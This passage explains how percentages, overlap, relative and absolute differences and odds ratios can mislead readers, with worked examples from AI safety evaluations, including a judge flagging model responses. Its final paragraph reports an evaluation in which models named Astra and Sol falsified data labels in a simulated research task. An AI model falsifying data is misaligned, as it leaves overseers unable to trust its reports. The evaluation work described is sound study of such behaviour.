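Five of these sentences contain percentages, which range from 4% to 84% for the same gap. They are hard to interpret partly because "no difference" is 0% for variance explained, 50% for U3 and both kinds of PS, and 100% for overlap. A reader who assumes that 0% always means no difference will think a PS of 61% is a huge difference, when it is only 11 points above the 50% baseline.

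To check how realistic its simulated coding tasks were, OpenAI showed a judge pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. OpenAI's system card reports that the judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time. A perfect simulation would score only 50%, because the judge would be guessing, so readers who compare 42.6% with 100% may think the simulation did worse than it did.

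The choice of figure can also push readers toward a conclusion. Hanel and Mehler note that U3 and PS emphasise differences between groups, while overlap emphasises similarities. A developer who wanted to reassure customers about model A could report that its scores had an 84% overlap with model B's, while a rival could report that 66% of A's scores were worse than B's average, and both would be telling the truth.

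### FLAGGED and the choice between absolute and relative

With 200 scenarios per model, the judge in FLAGGED would flag 44 of A's responses and 27 of B's. Here is that result in several formats:

| Format | Sentence | What a reader could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | The judge flagged 44 of A's 200 responses and 27 of B's. | All 71 responses were harmful. |
| Absolute difference | A's failure rate was 8.5 percentage points higher. | A fails 8.5% more often than B. |
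| Relative increase | A failed 63% more often than B. | A fails on 63% of scenarios. |
| Relative reduction | B failed 39% less often than A. | The gap is smaller than one of 63%. |
| Relative success | B responded safely 11% more often than A. | B fails 11% less often. |
| Odds ratio | A's odds of failure were 1.8 times as high. | A fails 1.8 times as often. |
| Extra failures | A produced one extra flag for about every 12 scenarios. | B never failed in 12 scenarios. |
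| Cohen's h | The effect size was 0.22, a small effect. | The extra failures do little harm. |

The counts are the easiest of these figures to check, but they include the judge's mistakes. On average, about 8 of A's 44 flags and 9 of B's 27 would be false alarms.

The relative figures of 63%, 39% and 11% are all calculated from the same 71 flags, and they look more precise than they are. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for "63% more often" runs from about 5% to 150% more, and the interval for the 8.5-point difference runs from about 1 to 16 points.

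Readers can't tell from a relative figure how common failures are, or from an absolute difference how often people will use the model. OpenAI's gap of 0.07 percentage points in serious flags amounts to a difference of about 720 flags per million tasks like those in the simulation, even though the gap sounds negligible.

A reader who remembers "half as many flags" but forgets that this refers only to serious flags would also overestimate the total improvement. Mild flags are far more common, and Astra received only 30% fewer of them.

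Even raw counts can mislead if the models had different numbers of attempts. In Apollo Research's test with a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol did so in 36 of 100 (36%). Sol's rate was more than 200 times Astra's, but a reader who saw only the counts would think it was about twice as high.
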